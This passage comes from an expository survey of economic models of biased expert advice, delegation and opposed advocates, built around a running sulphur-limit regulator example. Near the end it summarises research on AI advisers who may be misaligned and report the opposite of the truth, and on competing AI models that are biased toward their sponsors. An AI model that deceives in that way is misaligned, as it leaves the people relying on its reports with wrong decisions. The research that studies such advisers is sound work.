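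He also identifies cases in which the regulator should delegate to an intermediary. If the engineer's bias is 0.3, her loss is 0.090 when she delegates to him and 0.083 when she decides alone. She could instead delegate to a deputy with a bias of 0.15, who would listen to the engineer and then decide. The deputy's bias is close enough to the engineer's for the engineer to credibly send him one of two messages, and the regulator's loss falls to 0.066. If the engineer's bias is 0.1, no such deputy improves on delegating to the engineer directly.

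The regulator can also restrict the engineer's choice in advance, which is different from a veto. With a bias of b = 0.1, she can let the engineer choose any limit up to 0.9, which reduces her loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087. The best cap is 1 − b, and delegation with this cap beats deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5.

### When the principal knows something herself

Suppose the regulator's staff narrow the possible limits to an interval of length L, and the engineer knows what they found. Deciding alone now costs L²/12. For an engineer with a bias of 0.1, her expected losses are these:

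| What the regulator knows | Decides alone | Hears him, then decides | Lets him decide | Lets him decide, with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ is between 0 and 1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| θ to within 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0073 |
| θ to within 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0047 |

With L = 0.5, she should let the engineer decide without limits only if his bias is below 0.144, half the earlier threshold. With L = 0.25, she should keep the decision. His advice also becomes uninformative, because two messages now require a bias below L/4, or 0.0625. A cap would still make him slightly useful, but it would leave him a choice of only 5 milligrams. So the more precise her own information is, the less she can gain from the engineer as an adviser or as the decision-maker. Her gain also falls faster than in the benchmark with an honest adviser, where advice to a well-informed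 principal always had some value, though little.

All this assumes that the engineer can see what she knows. If he can't, her knowledge also changes what he is willing to say, and Moreno de Barreda shows that this can leave her worse off than if she were ignorant.

In the paper's opening example, the state is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the expert's bias is ⅓. If the decision maker knows nothing, the expert truthfully reports whether the state is 0. She then chooses 0 or ¾, and her expected loss is 0.042. He doesn't lie when the state is 0 because he wants ⅓, and 0 is closer to that than ¾ is. She does worse if she has a private signal that is right seven times in ten and never mistakes one extreme for the other. Suppose the state is 0 and she believes the expert's claim that it is higher. Her signal will usually be 0, which rules out 1, so she will choose ½. At most she will choose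 0.65. Both are closer to ⅓ than 0 is, so the expert lies. Because she expects this, she learns nothing from his report. She has only her signal to go on, and her expected loss is 0.071.

The principal's own information affects the expert's advice in two opposing ways. It pulls her decision back towards the truth, which makes exaggeration safer for him and his advice vaguer. But it also stops him from predicting exactly what she will do, and because he dislikes risk, this pushes him to be more precise. Moreno de Barreda proves that, with squared loss, the first effect can end communication altogether. This happens for any bias, however small, if the principal's signal is precise enough.

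She also works through an example with a bias of 0.05 and normally distributed errors in the decision maker's signal. Without a signal, the loss is 0.0159. A free signal with a standard error of 0.3 raises it to 0.0162. The decision maker gains from having a signal only if its standard error is below about 0.17, and when it is below about 0.09, the expert says nothing informative.

The harm in that case is small, and it arises only because she keeps the decision. Delegating to an expert with a bias of 0.05 would give her a loss of 0.0025 whatever her signal. She should take the decision back only once her own standard error falls to about 0.05, and the expert's advice stops well before then. A moderately informed principal who insists on deciding loses much more by not delegating than from the expert's reticence.

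The result depends on several conditions. The expert's bias must be below 0.25, since otherwise he gives no informative advice and a signal can only help the principal. The signal must be accurate enough to make his advice less informative, but not accurate enough to replace it. It must also be about the same thing he knows, and she must be unable to promise to ignore it. An expert who is extremely averse to risk may even reveal more when she has a signal. If she has to pay for information, the problem can get worse, because she may buy it only after vague advice, which gives the expert another reason to be vague.

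*Expert advice for amateurs* (Lai, 2014) reaches a milder conclusion with a different kind of knowledge. The amateur can tell whether the state is above or below a threshold that only she knows. The expert responds with more biased advice, which leaves some types of amateur worse off than if they were uninformed. An amateur whose threshold is close to 0 or 1 is probably one of them, since the threshold tells her almost nothing and the expert distorts his advice anyway. But in Lai's examples, when the expert's bias is moderate, such knowledge always benefits the amateur averaged over her possible thresholds. Whether a little knowledge is harmful therefore depends on its form, and neither paper gives a reason to think that harm is typical.

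A third kind of competence is the ability to understand a technical explanation. Franaszek (2018), in *When competence hurts*, studies a sender who always wants his project approved and must tell the truth, but can make it hard to follow. The facts are either simple or complex, and the receiver's competence is x, the probability that she understands a complex message. If she can't follow a message, she doesn't know whether the subject was hard, the sender was unclear, or she was slow to understand.

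Suppose a project is good with probability 0.6, half of all projects are simple, and the principal gains 1 from approving a good project and loses 1 from approving a bad one. If her competence x is 0.49, she rejects whatever she doesn't understand, so the sender explains good projects as well as he can. Her expected payoff is 0.45. If x is 0.99, there is another equilibrium in which she approves what she doesn't understand, because she would almost certainly have noticed if a project were simple and bad, so a message she doesn't understand is more likely to be about a good project. The sender then obscures the bad projects and doesn't explain the complex good ones, and her expected payoff is 0.40.

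Franaszek calls this the competence curse. It depends on her assumption that the sender's preferred equilibrium occurs. At x = 0.99 the informative equilibrium also exists, and the receiver would get 0.60 in it. A competent principal who could establish a reputation for rejecting whatever she can't understand would avoid the curse.

### A second expert

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers two experts who both know θ and speak in turn, in public, before the principal decides. If both lean the same way, she gains nothing from hearing a second expert and should consult only the less biased one. For biases of 1/40 and 1/9, Krishna and Morgan describe an equilibrium with four intervals, the longest covering two thirds of the range, and an expected loss of 0.025. Consulting only the less biased expert could reduce the loss to 0.008.

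If the experts lean in opposite directions and at least one of them is not an extremist, the principal does better to hear both than to hear one. Together they can reveal θ exactly over part of its range, even if each would reveal nothing when consulted alone.

A simple rule shows how an opposing expert can help the regulator and when that help fails. Suppose the regulator adopts the engineer's figure unless a health expert with the opposite bias of 0.1 objects, in which case the regulator subtracts 0.2. Let θ be 0.5. If the engineer says 0.5, the health expert, who wants 0.4, gains nothing by objecting, because 0.3 is just as far away. If the engineer says 0.55, the health expert objects and the limit falls to 0.35, which the engineer likes much less than 0.5. But if the engineer says 0.8, the objection lowers the limit to 0.6, which is exactly what he wants.

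Opposed experts help, but Krishna and Morgan prove that no equilibrium of their game, in which each expert sends one message, reveals θ everywhere. In the version published in 2001, they add that full revelation becomes possible in a longer debate that allows for rebuttal.

The principal learns nothing useful from two extremists, whether she hears them separately or together. The industry and environmental groups of the previous section are the limiting case. They face the same contest whatever θ is, so neither has a reason to vary what it says with θ. Their opposition was enough when both held certified records, but when the regulator can't check what they tell her, she also needs at least one adviser who cares about the facts.

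Migrow and colleagues cite Battaglini's (2002) result that biased experts can reveal everything if they are perfectly informed and the decision involves several issues. Roughly, the principal can then ask each expert about the combination of issues on which his interests match hers.

### Loyal advisers and competent ones

In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second expert with the same bias adds nothing, partly because he knows nothing new. Migrow and colleagues instead give each adviser a separate clue, which is either a yes or a no and is a yes with probability θ. They build on a result by Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013) that a leader with k independent clues has an expected loss of 1/(6(k + 2)).

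Changing one of those k clues, which include the adviser's and her own, moves her estimate by 1/(k + 2). The adviser gains from a lie only if it moves her estimate by less than 2b, because a larger move leaves her further from what he wants than the truth would. He is therefore truthful only if b is at most 1/(2(k + 2)). With more clues, each report moves her estimate less, so small lies become more tempting.

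With advisers whose bias is 0.1, this means that a leader can get truthful advice only if her clues and theirs total three or fewer. A leader with no clues of her own can consult three such advisers, a leader with two can consult one, and a leader with three can't get the truth from any of them. Her loss is 1/30 in each case, because each of the first three clues she learns for herself replaces one from an adviser.

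Delegation does badly in this setting because the adviser knows no more than the leader. Suppose each has one clue and the adviser's bias is 0.1. The leader loses 0.056 if she decides alone, 0.042 if she hears the adviser first, and 0.066 if she delegates. If she tells him her clue before delegating, she loses 0.052. The case for delegation in Dessein's model depends on how much better informed the agent is than the principal.

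Migrow and colleagues then consider a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, an expert or both. The loyalist's clue is sometimes wrong, while the expert's is as good as the leader's own, but the expert is more biased than the loyalist. If both biases are small and consultation takes little effort, she should hear both. As the expert's bias grows, she should first drop the loyalist. Without the loyalist's report, the expert's report carries more weight, so a lie would again move her decision further than he wants, and he stays truthful. If his bias grows further, he starts to lie even when she consults him alone, and she should replace him with the loyalist. If she is unsure how biased the expert is, a greater chance that he is on her side can justify consulting both again.

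They illustrate the pattern with Barack Obama, who kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, and with Jimmy Carter, who distrusted Washington and relied on associates from Georgia. They also argue that Boris Johnson would have done better without Dominic Cummings, because his presence discouraged others from giving honest advice. These cases illustrate the model but do little to test it, since nobody measured the biases and Johnson's government had many other problems.

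### Choosing between two offers

Sometimes the principal can't act on advice because she lacks the skill to carry out or even adjust what the experts propose. In *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, by Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, two experts with independent, imperfect estimates each commit to an action, and the principal must pick one of them to carry out his offer. If the experts are on balance biased upwards, she does best either in the equilibrium where she takes the lower offer or, in some cases, by delegating to the less biased expert.

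Suppose both engineers who bid for the job have a bias of 0.1 and estimates with a standard error of 0.1. An engineer whose offer wins can infer that his rival's estimate was higher, so his own was probably too low. This is the reverse of the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner has probably overestimated what he bought. Each engineer corrects for the likely underestimate by adding 0.056 to his offer on top of his bias. The lower of the two estimates is too low by the same 0.056 on average, so the regulator's average error is still 0.1, but the variance falls from 0.0100 to 0.0068. Her loss is 0.0168, compared with 0.0200 if she had simply delegated to one of them.

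If the biases are instead 0.1 and −0.1, the stricter expert makes the lower offer about 999 times in a thousand, so the principal in effect has one expert and her loss returns to almost 0.0200. Ambrus and colleagues conclude more generally that, in this equilibrium, she prefers two experts with the same bias to two with opposite biases. They also find that a second, biased expert helps her even when the first is known to be unbiased, because he adds information.

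This reverses both of Krishna and Morgan's main results, for two reasons. First, the experts have different information, so a second one with the same bias is not redundant. Second, the principal can't combine or adjust what they say, so an opponent's information is lost whenever she rejects his offer. But she needs very little competence, only enough to know which way the experts lean on balance and which of two numbers is smaller.

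A reward for being chosen can also help the principal. It makes the experts compete and leads them to exaggerate less, but a reward that is too large pushes the chosen action too far the other way. If the experts' biases are opposite and very large, she may gain by committing to occasionally take the worse offer, which keeps both experts closer to the truth.

### An adviser who may be on the wrong side

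So far the regulator has known how biased her advisers are. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) drop this assumption in *Robust Trust*, where the main application is AI systems. Their adviser is aligned with a known probability α, and then he reports his belief truthfully. Otherwise he may say anything, and the person he advises wants the highest payoff that can be guaranteed whatever he says.

Suppose a plant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the regulator must state a probability that it is safe. Her loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if the plant is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The adviser knows the answer, and the probability α that he is aligned is 0.8. If she believes him completely, a misaligned adviser can do the most harm by reporting the opposite of the truth, and her expected loss is 0.20. If she ignores him and states one half, her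 loss is 0.25. She does best to state 80% when he says "certainly safe" and 20% when he says "certainly unsafe", which lowers her expected loss to 0.16. If α were 0.6, believing him completely would give an expected loss of 0.40, much worse than ignoring him, while stating 60% or 40% would give 0.24.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that under the best rule, she always takes reported beliefs at face value within a trust region and replaces any report outside it with the nearest belief on its boundary. She then combines the result with her own information in the usual way. Moderate reports therefore get through intact, and she changes only extreme ones. This is nearly the opposite of what happens with an adviser whose bias is known, such as the engineer, whose reports were coarse over the whole range.

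When there are only two possible states, the adviser is worth hearing only if α exceeds one half. With more states, the threshold can be much lower, in some cases 1 divided by the number of states. If one of four plants is leaking and the adviser is aligned with probability 0.4, a regulator who inspects the plant he names finds the leak at least 40% of the time, compared with 25% if she picks at random.

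To use the rule, she must know α and how good the adviser's information would be if he were honest. If she overestimates α, the trust region will be too wide and will include reports that it should exclude. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, the rule may also be too cautious for an adviser with ordinary faults.

### An agent who has still to learn

The engineer already knew θ, so any disagreement between him and the regulator could only hurt her. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent who knows nothing yet and must decide how much to find out. The principal does not bear the cost of his learning, and she can't pay him for it because she can't verify it.

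In their simplest example, one of two policies is right. The principal and the agent both want the right one but may disagree about which it is likely to be. An agent who gives one policy a probability of μ, at least one half, gains 1 − μ from learning the truth, because that is his estimate of how likely he is to be wrong without it. Suppose the effort of learning is equivalent to a loss of 0.3 for him, and the principal is 80% sure that the limit should be loosened. An agent who shares her view would gain only 0.2, so he loosens the limit without investigating, and she expects him to be wrong one time in five. An agent who is only 60% sure would gain 0.4, so he learns the truth and chooses the right policy.

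In this example, no agent serves the principal better than one who is completely undecided. In the full model, the agent chooses what to learn as well as how much, and his initial opinion then affects his final decision. The best agent there leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues show that differences in preferences can have the same effect as differences in belief, and that she should hire the same agent whether he decides or only recommends.

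This qualifies the case for loyal agents without overturning it. Not all disagreement helps, since an agent who is as sure of the opposite policy as the principal is of hers would be no more curious than one who agrees with her. The benefit also disappears if the agent already has the information. A principal who is confident of her view and wants someone to check it should therefore not choose the person who agrees with her most, but one who wants to use an expert's existing knowledge should choose the least biased expert she can find.

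### Communication and delegation in the laboratory

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested how people choose between listening and delegating, using an experiment with 466 subjects at the University of Amsterdam. Each subject played either a manager or a worker throughout. The worker saw which of four states had occurred, but the manager did not. There were three projects, A, B and C. In each of three states, the same project was best for both players. In the fourth, A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, B gave each of them 80, and C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120.

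The probability of this conflict state was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the group. Subjects first played 20 rounds in which the manager decided after a message from the worker, and 20 in which the worker decided but the manager could rule out some projects beforehand. In each later round, the manager chose between these two arrangements. The table shows how often managers delegated in these later rounds and how many projects they allowed when they did. The last two rows cover the earlier rounds with messages. They show how closely messages followed the state and how closely decisions followed the messages, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

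| | Conflict 25% | Conflict 40% | Conflict 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who delegated | 37% | 35% | 29% |
| Projects allowed, on average | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Link between state and message | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Link between message and decision | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

As conflict became more likely, managers allowed significantly fewer projects when they delegated. The delegation rate also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Managers valued being able to limit the projects. In sessions where Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof removed this option, so that delegating meant allowing all three projects, the delegation rate was only 15% at a 40% chance of conflict and 6% at a 60% chance.

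Most managers kept the decision, but this does not contradict Dessein, because in this game the worker's interests depend on the state and theory does not clearly predict which arrangement managers should prefer. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof describe an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim (2012) in which theory favoured delegation in one of the two games, and many managers still refused to delegate.

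The managers here did not obviously choose badly either. In the rounds where they could not choose the arrangement, they earned significantly more by listening than by delegating when the chance of conflict was 40%, and the difference was not significant otherwise. With a 60% chance of conflict, they earned less under either arrangement than they would have by ignoring the worker and always picking project A.

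The groups are not perfectly comparable. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof collected the data in two waves, the first in 2014 and without preregistration. Only the 40% condition appeared in both waves, and the messages available to workers changed between them. Comparisons within each wave mostly point in the same direction as the table, though not all are significant.

Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed, but when interests conflicted they admitted it in only 2% to 12% of cases. When conflict was likely, their messages were still far more informative than standard theory predicts. The theory predicts that messages carry no information when the probability of conflict is 60%.

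Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few credulous managers could account for this. In one of the states where interests agree, C pays both sides 100 and B pays both 10. If every manager is suspicious, a worker in that state may as well send the message that gets him B. But if more than one manager in ten will believe him, he does better on average by telling the truth. Strategic workers then have a reason to be honest whenever interests agree, which makes their messages more useful to suspicious managers as well. By contrast, in Ottaviani's model of financial advice, sophisticated investors hurt naive ones by making the adviser exaggerate more. The explanation fits the averages, but separate tests of honesty and credulity at the end of each session did not strongly predict how individual subjects had behaved.

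## Choosing between two opposed cases

Opposed advocates often agree on the evidence but disagree about what it means. Suppose an industry group and an environmental group accept the same monitoring records and hospital admissions figures. These figures support a loose sulphur limit under the industry group's model and a tight one under the environmental group's. The regulator could not have built either model, but she has to choose between them. How well she chooses depends on her discrimination, λ.

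### Asking for more or winning more often

Froeb and colleagues study this problem as a trial over damages. Everyone knows all the evidence, so the court is better informed than the naive juries that see only what each side selects. Each party proposes a model, meaning a probability distribution that could have produced the evidence. Its mean is the level of damages, and its spread is how far a single piece of evidence tends to lie from the mean. The court judges, with some error, which model makes the evidence more likely and awards that model's mean as damages.

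If a court makes no errors, both parties will present the most likely model. If the plaintiff asked for slightly more than that model supports, the defendant could win for certain with a model that was a little more likely and had lower damages. Likewise, if the defendant's figure were slightly too low, the plaintiff could win with a more likely model that had higher damages. The court therefore reaches the best interpretation even though it could not construct that interpretation itself. Appointing a neutral expert, which Froeb and colleagues call probably the most common proposal for reforming American justice, would not improve its decision.

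Real courts make errors. Froeb and colleagues cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that the smallest change in odds people can normally perceive is from evens to about 5 to 4. If the less likely model sometimes wins, a plaintiff who asks for more wins less often but receives more when he does win, and each party exaggerates until these two effects balance. With λ = 0, exaggerating does not lower a party's chance of winning, so both parties make the most extreme claims they can.

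In the worked example, damages lie between 0 and 1, λ is 1, and the two pieces of evidence are at 0.2 and 0.5. Under the most likely model, damages are 0.349. The plaintiff claims 0.507 and wins 43% of the time, while the defendant claims 0.253. The average award is 0.362, which is 0.013 too high.

This bias favours the plaintiff, although the evidence lies mostly in the lower half of the scale and so favours the defendant. When the evidence is near the bottom, an advocate has more room to explain it with a higher mean than with a lower one, so exaggerating upwards damages credibility less. The plaintiff also proposes a model with about twice the variance of the defendant's. A wide spread makes evidence far from the mean less surprising, so he is in effect arguing that the evidence doesn't prove much.

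Froeb and colleagues stress the bias, but chance is a much larger source of error in the court's awards. The two claims are 0.254 apart and either may win, so the variance of the award is about 0.016, while the squared bias is less than 0.0002.

Both problems shrink as λ rises. Exaggeration then reduces credibility more, so the claims move towards the most likely model from either side. The average award approaches that model faster than the claims do, because the remaining exaggerations largely cancel. More evidence has the same effect, since it makes any model far from the truth look much less likely. Froeb and colleagues also prove that there is no bias at any λ if equal exaggerations reduce the two sides' credibility equally.

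"Advice from Opposed Advocates and the Choice to Delegate: How the Principal's Competence Matters" suggests that the same logic applies to a manager who settles disagreements between subordinates. Even if she always goes by the evidence, her decisions will be noisy and perhaps biased, because the subordinates chose the alternatives with her errors in mind.

### An illustration with two proposals

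An invented illustration shows how much the advocates respond to the principal's discrimination. Let the best action be 0, with one unit equal to 10 milligrams. The environmental group proposes −x and wants the limit as low as possible. The industry group proposes y and wants it as high as possible. The industry group's proposal wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(λ(y² − x²))).

This is the formula of Froeb and colleagues for a case in which the likelihood of a proposal falls off with its squared distance from the right answer, like a bell curve. The average action is Py − (1 − P)x, or P(x + y) − x. If the industry group raises y slightly, it gains P for each unit of increase because it gets more when it wins. It loses 2λyP(1 − P) × (x + y), because it wins less often and each lost win moves the action from y down to −x. At the best y these are equal, so

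1 = 2λy(x + y)(1 − P).

The other group faces the mirror image of this problem. In equilibrium x = y and P = ½, and the condition reduces to 2λy² = 1. Hence

x = y = 1/√(2λ), and the expected loss is 1/(2λ).

Quadrupling λ halves the distance of both proposals from the right answer and cuts the loss to a quarter. The principal is still equally likely to choose either proposal, since the two are equally bad. But her ability to discriminate makes a worse proposal less likely to win, which leads both advocates to propose something closer to the right answer. In equilibrium, all of the benefit comes from this change in their proposals.

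How much the advocates help depends on how well she would do alone. Suppose that if she decides alone, she picks an action between −1 and 1 with a probability density proportional to exp(−λa²), which is the same noisy rule applied to every limit in the range instead of just two. If she hears the two cases, she must adopt one of the proposals, but suppose that hearing them raises her λ by 1 because each side points out flaws in the other's model.

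| Initial λ | Loss when deciding alone | Proposals after the hearing | Loss after the hearing | Value of the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | ±0.71 | 0.500 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.291 | ±0.58 | 0.333 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.254 | ±0.50 | 0.250 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.193 | ±0.41 | 0.167 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.120 | ±0.32 | 0.100 | +0.02 |
| 10 | 0.050 | ±0.21 | 0.045 | under 0.01 |

The value of the hearing rises and then falls as the regulator's discrimination, λ, increases. A regulator with no discrimination picks a limit at random if she decides alone, and typically misses by about 5.8 milligrams. The hearing makes her a slightly better judge, but she then has to choose between two proposals that are each 7.1 milligrams off. A regulator with a high λ loses about 1/(2λ) whether she decides alone or chooses between proposals. The hearing helps her only by raising λ to λ + 1, which is worth 1/(2λ)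 − 1/(2(λ + 1)), or 1/(2λ(λ + 1)), and this gain shrinks quickly as λ grows.

The largest gain is about 0.027, when λ is about 2.3. That reduces her typical miss from 4.2 milligrams to 3.9, which may not be enough to justify a hearing.

### How far the hump depends on the assumptions

The result depends on how much the regulator learns from the hearing. If the hearing raised λ by more than 1.5, even a regulator who started at λ = 0 would gain. If it raised λ by 3, the hump would disappear and that regulator would gain the most, 0.17, compared with 0.13 for one who started at λ = 1. So Milgrom and Roberts's idea that opposed advisers help the least competent principal most can hold here too, if she learns a great deal from them.

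Weak judges may well learn less than strong ones. Suppose the hearing raises λ by λ/(1 + λ) instead of by 1, so that a judge who starts at λ = 0 learns nothing and a very good judge gains almost a full point. The value is then −0.67 at λ = 0, −0.31 at λ = 0.5 and −0.08 at λ = 1. The regulator breaks even at about λ = 1.8 instead of just under 1, and the largest gain falls to 0.017, when λ is slightly above 3.

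Advisers can also change what they provide when information is hard to absorb. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2020) consider two drug companies and a doctor who must prescribe one of their drugs. The companies cannot lie, but each decides how much research on its own drug to publish. The more the doctor learns from reading, the more effort it takes. Jain and Whitmeyer cite an estimate that a doctor would need six hundred hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

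If reading takes enough effort, the companies can reach an equilibrium where the doctor learns as much as she would if she controlled what they published. She then wants to study only one drug, since learning that it is bad is reason enough to prescribe the other. If the company she planned to study held back its results, she would study its rival's drug instead and choose correctly just as often, so the company gains nothing by holding back. When reading takes little or no effort, full disclosure is not an equilibrium.

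This result is some comfort for a principal who absorbs information slowly, because it means the companies have no reason to make her problem worse. But she must be aware of her limitation and allocate her attention sensibly, and she still learns less than a faster reader would.

The rule that the principal must adopt one of the proposals matters even more. Froeb and colleagues compare their court to final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's offer, whereas in conventional arbitration she may compromise. If the court instead awards an average of the two claims, weighted by the probability that each would have won, the parties face the same incentives and make the same claims, so averaging removes the variance but leaves the bias.

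The illustration has no bias, so a regulator who takes this weighted average gets exactly 0 and loses nothing, even if her λ is low. This is unrealistic because it assumes she weighs the cases without error, even though she makes errors when choosing between them. If her weights vary between occasions, some of the variance returns.

An equal split is much less reliable. If she always takes the midpoint, the advocates lose nothing by exaggerating, and both propose the most extreme limit allowed. The midpoint is right in the illustration only because the best action happens to be in the middle of the permitted range, which runs from −1 to 1. If the range ran from −1 to 3, she would set the limit at 1 regardless of the evidence. Some decisions also can't be split, such as whether to allow a merger.

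If the regulator instead hears both sides and can then choose any limit, with her λ one point higher, the value of the hearing is 0.08 when she starts at λ = 0, 0.06 at 1, 0.04 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. This value is always positive and falls as her competence rises, as it did with an honest adviser. So the hump comes from confining her to the two proposals. A principal with little discrimination should use opposed advocates to learn about the question and avoid procedures that force her to adopt one side's case. This advice assumes that her errors centre on the right answer. If she scored proposals by the wrong target, more discrimination would only bring her closer to that target.

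### When one side has more resources

Suppose the industry group has better lawyers and clearer charts, which double its odds of winning whatever the two sides propose. If the proposals were equally good, the group would win two times in three.

Its best response is to use part of this advantage to ask for more. Let t be the ratio of its distance from the right answer to its opponent's, so that t = y/x, and let R be the factor by which its resources multiply its odds. Solving the two groups' conditions together gives

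t · exp((t − 1/t)/2) = R and xy = 1/(2λ).

For R = 2, t is about 1.41. If the regulator's λ is 3 after the hearing, the industry group proposes a limit 4.8 milligrams too loose and the environmental group proposes one 3.4 milligrams too tight. The industry group wins only 58% of the time, so an observer judging by win rates would underestimate the effect of its money.

The expected loss is now

1/(2λ) + (t − 2 + 1/t)/(2λ).

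The first term is the variance, which is unchanged. The second is squared bias, caused entirely by the difference in resources. For R = 2, it makes the loss 12% higher than with equal resources. For a regulator who started at λ = 2, this reduces the already small gain from the hearing from 0.027 to 0.007. If the industry group's resources tripled its odds, the loss would be 29% higher, and she would do better to decide alone. Taking the weighted average would remove the variance but leave the bias.

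In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026) also find that the division of resources matters. In their model, the two sides send truthful reports and choose only when to send them. In a regulatory version, a plant switches at random between complying with its limit and violating it. The regulator can't observe the plant, so she can either believe the latest report until the next one arrives or ignore all reports and assume the plant complies. The environmental group wants her to believe the plant is violating its limit, the industry group wants her to believe it complies, and each has a budget that limits how often it can report.

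An environmental group on its own would report violations promptly and compliance rarely. It would report compliance just often enough for the regulator to keep following its reports, so she would do no better than if she ignored it. If the industry group sends a few reports of compliance, the environmental group needs to send fewer of its own and can use more of its budget to report violations. The industry group therefore does best either to stay silent or to use its whole budget to report compliance.

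In Gundogan and Bastopcu's numerical example, the plant complies 60% of the time, so a regulator who ignores all reports is right 60% of the time. If only one group can report, she is still right 60% of the time, however large that group's budget. If the environmental group has a budget of 2, the industry group stays silent until its own budget reaches 2. At that point the industry group is indifferent between silence and full reporting, but the regulator is right 66% of the time if it reports and 60% if it doesn't. As the industry group's budget grows without limit, her accuracy approaches 76%.

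For a fixed total budget of 8, the best division is 3.5 for the environmental group and 4.5 for the industry group, which makes her right 74% of the time. Under Gundogan and Bastopcu's formulas, she gains something as long as the environmental group has at least about 17% of the total and the industry group at least about 14%. If either group has less than that, she is back to being right 60% of the time.

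In this model, the weaker side can be much weaker before competition stops helping, whereas in the illustration a threefold advantage was enough to make the hearing harmful. The two results aren't directly comparable, because in the model nobody argues about interpretation and the regulator can always ignore the reports. She also infers nothing from silence, though a more sophisticated regulator would draw inferences from it.

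### When a mix of the advisers' goals matches the principal's

So far, advocates have exploited the principal's noisy judgement. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) identifies a condition under which a noisy principal still does nearly as well with several biased advisers as with one who shares her goals. The principal in the paper is a person who consults AI models from competing companies, but the argument applies to any advisers who commit in advance to how they will respond.

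The condition is that the principal's payoff from each action in each state must be close to a weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus or minus a constant. The largest remaining gap is ε, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model is designed to recommend good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a model, the favouritism cancels in the average, leaving the doctor's own goal.

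The central proof starts from any equilibrium and assumes that if one adviser switched to behaving like a perfectly aligned adviser, the principal would act the same way whichever adviser switched. In equilibrium, no adviser would prefer the outcome of that switch. The principal's goal is a weighted average of the advisers' goals, so she wouldn't prefer it either. She must therefore already do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, less at most 2ε, even if she doesn't know the weights.

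The supposition holds exactly if an aligned adviser could show the principal which action is best, since she would then take it no matter who told her. The case of a noisy principal requires a different argument. Collina and colleagues assume that she honestly reports her current estimates in each round of conversation. At the end, she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff), a rule economists call quantal response. This rule has the same form as the one for choosing between two proposals, except that she can pick any action and compares payoffs instead of likelihoods.

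Suppose that talking to a single honest adviser would bring her estimates to within η of the correct values. Then in every equilibrium with the biased advisers, the most she can lose compared with having that honest adviser is

2ε + exp(4λη) − 1.

Noise is not a problem in this comparison, because the principal would choose just as noisily after talking to the honest adviser. A higher λ weakens the guarantee, because the proof relies on her acting much the same whichever adviser informed her, and she may not if she reacts sharply to small differences in her estimates.

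Compared with the best choice she could make with everyone's information, she may lose up to a further 2η + ln(n)/λ, where n is the number of actions. The ln(n)/λ term is the loss from noise, which shrinks as λ rises. With ten actions, ε = 0 and η = 0.001, the most she can lose in total is 0.48 at λ = 5, 0.20 at λ = 23 and 0.52 at λ = 100. These are upper limits, so they don't mean that a sharper principal does worse.

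The guarantee for the noisy principal has demanding assumptions. Her information and the advisers' must be substitutes, not complements. She must update her beliefs correctly, and the conversation may have to be very long. With ten actions and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas of Collina and colleagues guarantee an η of 0.001 only after about 3 × 10²⁷ rounds. Real conversations might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

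The principal needs none of this if she first evaluates the advisers and then consults only the one that serves her best. In every equilibrium, she gets at most 2ε less than a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, provided she makes the best use of the adviser she picks. She would pick any adviser who switched to aligned behaviour, so it doesn't matter which one switches.

### Whether two exactly opposed advocates qualify

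The payoffs of two exactly opposed advocates add up to a constant. Maximizing a weighted average of their payoffs therefore means choosing what the more heavily weighted advocate wants or, if the weights are equal, being indifferent among all actions. Neither matches the goal of a principal whose best action depends on the facts.

Suppose the regulator can only tighten or loosen the limit, and gets 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 if she doesn't. The industry group gets 1 if she loosens it, and the environmental group gets 1 if she tightens it. Neither group's payoff depends on which choice is correct, so no mixture of their payoffs does either. The mixture that best approximates the regulator's payoff gives 0.5 to both choices. Then ε is 0.5, and a guarantee of the best payoff minus 2ε is only a guarantee of at least 0, which she gets even if she chooses wrongly.

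Two experts with equal and opposite biases can meet the condition exactly, while two who are biased in the same direction never can. If one expert wants θ + b, the other wants θ − b, and each has a squared loss, their average loss is (a − θ)² + b². This is the principal's own loss plus a constant, so ε is zero. The engineer with a bias of 0.1 and the health expert with the opposite bias therefore meet the condition exactly.

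Krishna and Morgan proved that two such experts cannot reveal everything if each sends one message. Collina and colleagues get a stronger result because their advisers commit in advance to how they will answer. They argue that this commitment assumption suits current AI systems, because developers fix the parameters before people use them. They say that models of cheap talk may become more relevant if AI systems change more as they are used.

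People can want opposite verdicts and still meet the condition, if they care somewhat about the facts. Collina and colleagues describe a prosecutor who gets a payoff of 2 when a guilty defendant is convicted and 1 when an innocent one is. The defence lawyer gets 2 when an innocent defendant is acquitted and 1 when a guilty one is. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, so she gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. This resembles the second case in Milgrom and Roberts, where the decision-maker tries to advance the parties' combined welfare.

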